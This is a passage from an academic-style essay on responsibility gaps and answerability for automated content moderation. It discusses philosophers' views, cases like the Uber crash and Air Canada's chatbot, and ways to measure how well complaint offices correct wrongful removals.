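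The last step is overstated if it means that an output nobody vouches for is worthless as evidence. Brandom describes a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. The parrot asserts nothing, but Brandom allows that a listener can infer that something red is nearby. Tree rings are good evidence of a tree's age even though no one vouches for them. Sparrow and Flenady accept inferences of this kind and say that the person who draws them is responsible for them.

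Testimony differs from other evidence mainly in who has to defend the conclusion. If a moderator relies on a Kenyan linguist's statement that "tugeges" no longer refers only to Kikuyu voters, the moderator can send doubters to the linguist. A moderator who relies on software has nobody to send them to unless some person has vouched for it. Citing the software's output may excuse the moderator for removing content, but it doesn't justify the removal.

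Sparrow and Flenady say that a person who vouches for a machine needn't always understand how it works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgment has watched it perform reliably over time, and a good benchmark could supply part of the evidence for that reliability. But reliability doesn't settle every objection to using a machine. Police who rely on predictions to justify arrests in a minority community they have long over-policed have to defend the practice as well as the software.

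Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* starts from similar ideas about speech but reaches a different conclusion. A promise creates an obligation to a particular person. If a chatbot promises to be more careful next time and isn't, the user has a complaint against whoever made the promise. Löhr doubts that treating the chatbot as a stand-in for its owner can explain this, and prefers to broaden the concept of responsibility to cover chatbots. This might describe conversations with chatbots better, but it wouldn't have helped the Kenyan user unless the chatbot could also remove the strike.

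### The responsibility gap and its critics

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some machines do, because people are responsible only for what they control. The operator of an ordinary machine answers for it as long as it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after it is sold. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a large financial loss. The operator didn't instruct the lift to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it.

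Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If one committed what would otherwise be a war crime, its programmers could say they had warned of its limits, its commander could say it had picked its own target, and punishing the weapon would make no sense.

The argument is weaker for content moderation than for these examples. Meta can't foresee which posts its software will get wrong, but it can estimate how many by testing the software. If a platform knows that 2% of its removals are mistakes and keeps making a million removals a month, it can hardly claim to be surprised by the 20,000 mistakes. Error rates therefore help close the gap by giving the people in charge the foresight that responsibility requires. Matthias similarly concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

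In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman divides those who reply to this argument into people who deny there are gaps, people who accept them without much concern, and people who find them worrying. Tigard (2020) takes the first position in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, holding that ordinary practices of responsibility are flexible enough to cope with the new technology. Löhr reports a common form of this denial, according to which some supposed gaps are just accidents, where nobody would expect to find a culprit, and others are cases where the company should have tested more or the driver should have paid attention.

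Kiener also denies the gap, arguing that too many people are responsible. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer, Carol, designs a self-driving car to speed up when its sensors detect clear conditions. The software sometimes mistakes a brief break in fog for clear weather. The car's owner, Dan, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan both helped cause a harm they had a duty to guard against, so both are answerable, and so are any testers and designers who contributed. On this view, answerability doesn't come in degrees, although some people may have a stronger obligation to answer than others.

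This is more convincing than the idea of a gap, at least for answerability. Several people contributed to the Kenyan removal, including those who listed the word, those who built the software that matched it, and the moderator who upheld the result. But having many responsible people may not help the user much if each refers the complaint to another. System E's office solves this by giving users one place to complain, even when another part of the company is at fault.

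The philosopher John Danaher defends some responsibility gaps in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. In some choices every option wrongs someone, and the people who have to choose suffer for it. Giving such choices to a machine could spare them that burden. This has some appeal for a moderator who spends all day choosing between silencing people and exposing others to abuse. It is less attractive to the people affected, who would still be wronged but would have nobody to take it up with.

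### When the nearest person takes the blame

Organisations that fear a gap in responsibility may put a person next to the machine and call that person responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, a human operator with little control may take the blame for a system's failure, which protects the system's makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, but the control panel had misled them. A light seemed to show that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close it had been sent.

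In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, the first death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car. The human operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and, as Löhr notes, received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. American investigators found that the operator had been looking at a phone, so the operator did have some control. But they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of operators, and found that the software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Both the operator and the company could have done more, so the case isn't a good example of a responsibility gap, but it does show how the person at the controls can end up as the only one convicted.

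Moderators can easily be put in the same position. If a platform gives a moderator 36 seconds per post and a slur list that moderators can't change, it can't fairly blame the moderator for following the list. Having someone confirm each removal doesn't make the platform more answerable. Sparrow and Flenady observe that AI would be just as troubling in war if it only listed targets and soldiers attacked them as a matter of routine.

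### The case for putting accuracy first

Answerability can also do more harm than good. Suppose a platform can afford only one of two systems. The first wrongly removes 200 posts out of 10,000, and nobody hears complaints. The second wrongly removes 500, but an office restores the post whenever a wronged author complains. If 30% of those authors complain, 350 wrongful removals stand, and anyone who prefers the second system has to justify the additional 150. More than 60% would have to complain for the second system to leave fewer mistakes uncorrected, and those who do complain may well be the most confident and best informed.

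The choice can be harder in medicine. Another of Matthias's examples is a system that checks biopsies for lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. Matthias points out that requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would defeat the purpose, because the system is used only when there is no expert to consult. Patients there might then get no diagnosis at all.

However, a health ministry can answer for the system without examining any cells. It can explain why it chose the system, publish how often it is wrong, and pay for a second test when a patient gets a positive result. Answering for a tool usually takes less work than checking everything it does, so few real choices are as stark as these examples. It still takes resources, and Wang and colleagues made the same point about letting people contest decisions.

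Accuracy also affects who deserves blame. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent for not taking a precaution if

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose having a person check a removal costs 50 cents and catches every mistake, and a wrongful removal does $20 worth of harm. The check is worth its cost if more than 0.50/20, or 2.5%, of removals are wrong. A platform that skips it is careless if 5% are wrong, because the expected harm is $1 per removal, but not if 1% are, because the expected harm is then 20 cents. So precision can determine whether relying on the software was reasonable, once someone has made the value judgment that a wrongful removal is as bad as losing $20. But even at 1%, someone whose post was wrongly removed can still ask for an explanation and for the post back. The platform is less to blame if its software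 performs well, but it must still answer for the removal, just as the lorry driver must still answer for what happened despite driving carefully.

Finally, organisations can answer for their tools, whatever philosophers conclude about machines. Boyd (2026), in *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, describes a German case in which Google's AI summaries wrongly told people that two publishers were scams. Google argued that it had warned users that AI can make mistakes and that its summaries only passed on what others had written. The court held Google liable, partly because the summary contained claims that no one else had made. Google plans to appeal. Boyd compares Google to a friend who confidently gives bad directions and still owes an apology after saying that nobody is perfect. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements,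 and ordered the airline to pay a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about a discount.

On this view, the comparison of E and F is not a criticism of metrics, just as a crash-test rating isn't meant to reflect whether a car's owner has insurance. This reply is fair as long as people use the score only to describe the software. But a platform that closes its complaints office because its accuracy has reached 99% is making the same kind of mistake as a driver who cancels their insurance because their car has a good crash-test rating.

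### Measuring answerability

If answerability matters and output metrics miss it, evaluators could try to measure it directly. They could assess how often an office reverses decisions, how quickly it corrects mistakes, and how good its reasons are.

A reversal rate means little on its own. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 complaints, of which independent reviewers consider 400 justified. Both offices reverse 300 decisions, but the first looks into every complaint, while the second picks its 300 at random.

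| | Careful office | Random office |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | 30% | 30% |
| Justified complaints among the reversals | 280 | about 120 |
| Precision | 93% | about 40% |
| Recall | 70% | about 30% |

Precision and recall distinguish the offices, but both need a ground truth, which the reviewers' verdicts supply. If the reviewers accept the slur list without question, they will mark an office down for restoring the Kenyan comment.

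The time it takes to correct a mistake is easier to measure, but an average can mislead. If an office restores 60 of 100 wrongly removed posts within a day and never restores the other 40, its average for restored posts is under a day. A better figure would be the share of all wrongful removals that it corrects while the correction is still useful. By July 2025, when Meta restored the Kenyan comment, the African Union had long since filled the position people had been arguing about. Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a correction. Restoring the comment, removing the strike and taking the word off the list are different remedies, and only the last protects other users.

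Checking whether an office responds to reasons is a better test than using a rubric to grade the reasons it gives, because a language model can write good reasons for an office that never reconsiders anything. Readers might then accept those reasons without checking, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues call epistemia. With the platform's consent, auditors could submit pairs of complaints about similar removals. One complaint in each pair would contain a decisive fact about how Kenyans use the word, and the other would be equally polite but irrelevant. An office that responds to reasons will reverse more decisions when the complaint contains the fact. This resembles the tests of moral competence that change one detail of a case at a time.

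A system could pass all these tests without any people in the office. A model with the authority to restore posts could review every complaint within seconds, change its decisions when it should, and explain them clearly. Many users would prefer that to waiting five months. But if the model itself went wrong, they would need someone else to complain to, and eventually that has to be a person or an organisation that can bear the consequences.

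These measures show how well an office answers complaints, but not whether it has to answer them. Suppose two people each send a friend $100 every month, one as a gift and the other to repay a loan. The bank records look the same, but only the friend who made the loan has grounds for complaint if the money stops. An office that answers complaints out of goodwill could have excellent figures until the company closes it to save money. Finding out whether users have a claim requires reading the law and the platform's commitments, and checking who can enforce them. For example, the Oversight Board's decision on an individual post binds Meta, but its recommendations about Meta's rules don't. If Meta followed both equally often, a compliance rate would not show this difference.
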